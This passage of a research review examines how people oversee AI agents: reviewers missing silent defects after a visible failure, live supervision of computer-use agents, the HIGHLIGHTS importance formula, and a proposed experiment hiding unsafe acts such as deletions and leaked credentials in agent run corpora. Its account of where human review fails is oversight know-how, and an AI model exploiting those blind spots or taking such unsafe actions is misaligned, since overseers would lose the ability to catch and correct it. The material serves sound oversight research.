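The time people spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on the tasks where they fixed it, against 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A viewer that counts clicks as a sign of careful review could therefore reward the wrong behavior. Self-rated thoroughness was also more informative than confidence. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed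 the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it.

Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects than beginners, 57% against 17%, though the groups had only seven and six members. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Most worryingly, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If one good result is enough to make people less vigilant, a reviewer who reads hundreds of ordinary runs in a row will be poorly prepared for a bad one.

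This fits the irony of automation, an older idea that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to agents and warns that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events. Silent defects were not rare in the programming study, where a third of the tasks had them. Participants also had no graph, and they reviewed code they had just requested rather than records of many past runs.

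### Watching an agent as it works

A reviewer who reads a graph after an agent has acted can't prevent the harm. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for 48 participants to supervise an agent on live websites, with the chance to intervene as it worked. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies that involved a plan, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones didn't improve as much.

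In interviews, Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision. This also matters for graph design, because a node labeled "delete" doesn't show that the deletion needed a decision.

Live displays also divide reviewers' attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants saw an agent's written plan beside its actions on a website. Eight said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. A graph of a finished run avoids this problem because the reviewer can stop at any step.

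Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how to divide their attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents. Reviewing finished work was the most visible part of their oversight, but they also revised plans with the agent before it started and steered it as it worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the reviews these developers reported as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full inspection. A graph that helps only people who study it patiently may be of little use to them.

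### Choosing which moments to show

Reviewers would need less patience if a tool showed them only the steps that matter, which are a minority in most runs. In *HANSEL*, Zhang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of a web agent by hand and found that the average run had 12.3 steps, only 3.1 of which contained evidence for checking the answer.

Researchers faced a similar problem with game-playing agents before language model agents became common. These agents learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and nobody can watch them in every situation. In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarizes such an agent in a few short video clips. It measures the importance of a situation s by

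I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a. A situation is important if the best available action is much better than the worst one. In an experiment with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, people who watched clips chosen this way were better at telling which agents played well than people who watched clips chosen without regard to importance.

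The experiment showed that the choice of moments can change what people learn about an agent, but it tested only their judgment of the agent's skill. The formula has a serious gap for safety because it uses the agent's own estimates. If deleting a user's notes has no effect on the reward, those estimates give no reason to treat the choice as important, and reviewers may never see the clip. With a state graph, reviewers can find rare steps without such estimates, although many of those steps are harmless.

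### An experiment with hidden unsafe acts

None of these experiments hides a few unsafe acts in a large corpus and compares reviewers who have a mined graph with reviewers who don't. Such an experiment would directly test whether a graph helps people notice rare unsafe runs, and it wouldn't need new technology.

The corpus would have to contain harmless steps that look alarming as well as the planted bad ones. Among the 355,942 tool calls that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced changes to a shared repository. At that rate, 1,000 runs of 20 steps each would contain about 65 such commands, and a reviewer who flagged all of them would not have singled out the bad one. Some reviewers should also get a corpus with no planted acts, to measure how often people accuse an agent that has done nothing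 wrong.

The person who builds the graph must not know which acts the researchers have planted. Otherwise the builder could easily inflate the result by adding a label such as "edit a test file". For the same reason, the builder should finalize the labels and the filter before the researchers plant anything. The planted acts should include some that the graph probably can't show, such as the leaked credentials in case C, because a test made up only of acts that appear as rare arrows would favor the graph.

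Reviewers should be asked to report unacceptable conduct without being told which act to look for. One group could have the raw traces and a good text search. A second could have the same tools and the graph, with each arrow linked to the steps behind it. A third could have a plain list of the rarest transitions with the same links. If the third group did as well as the second, the benefit would come from counting transitions, and drawing them would be unnecessary.

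The researchers should record which runs each person opened and which they reported. This would show whether people missed a problem because they didn't open the run or because they opened it and didn't recognize the problem. The researchers should also ask people how confident they are, since a graph could do harm if it made them more confident but no more accurate.

Finally, the groups have to be large enough. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of reviewers who find the planted act in two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

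n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If a graph raised the share from 20% to 50%, 36 people per group would be enough. If it raised the share only to 30%, the experiment would need about 290 per group, far more than the 5 to 48 people in the studies above. Giving each person several corpora would reduce the number, but someone who has already found one planted act knows what kind of thing to look for in the next corpus.
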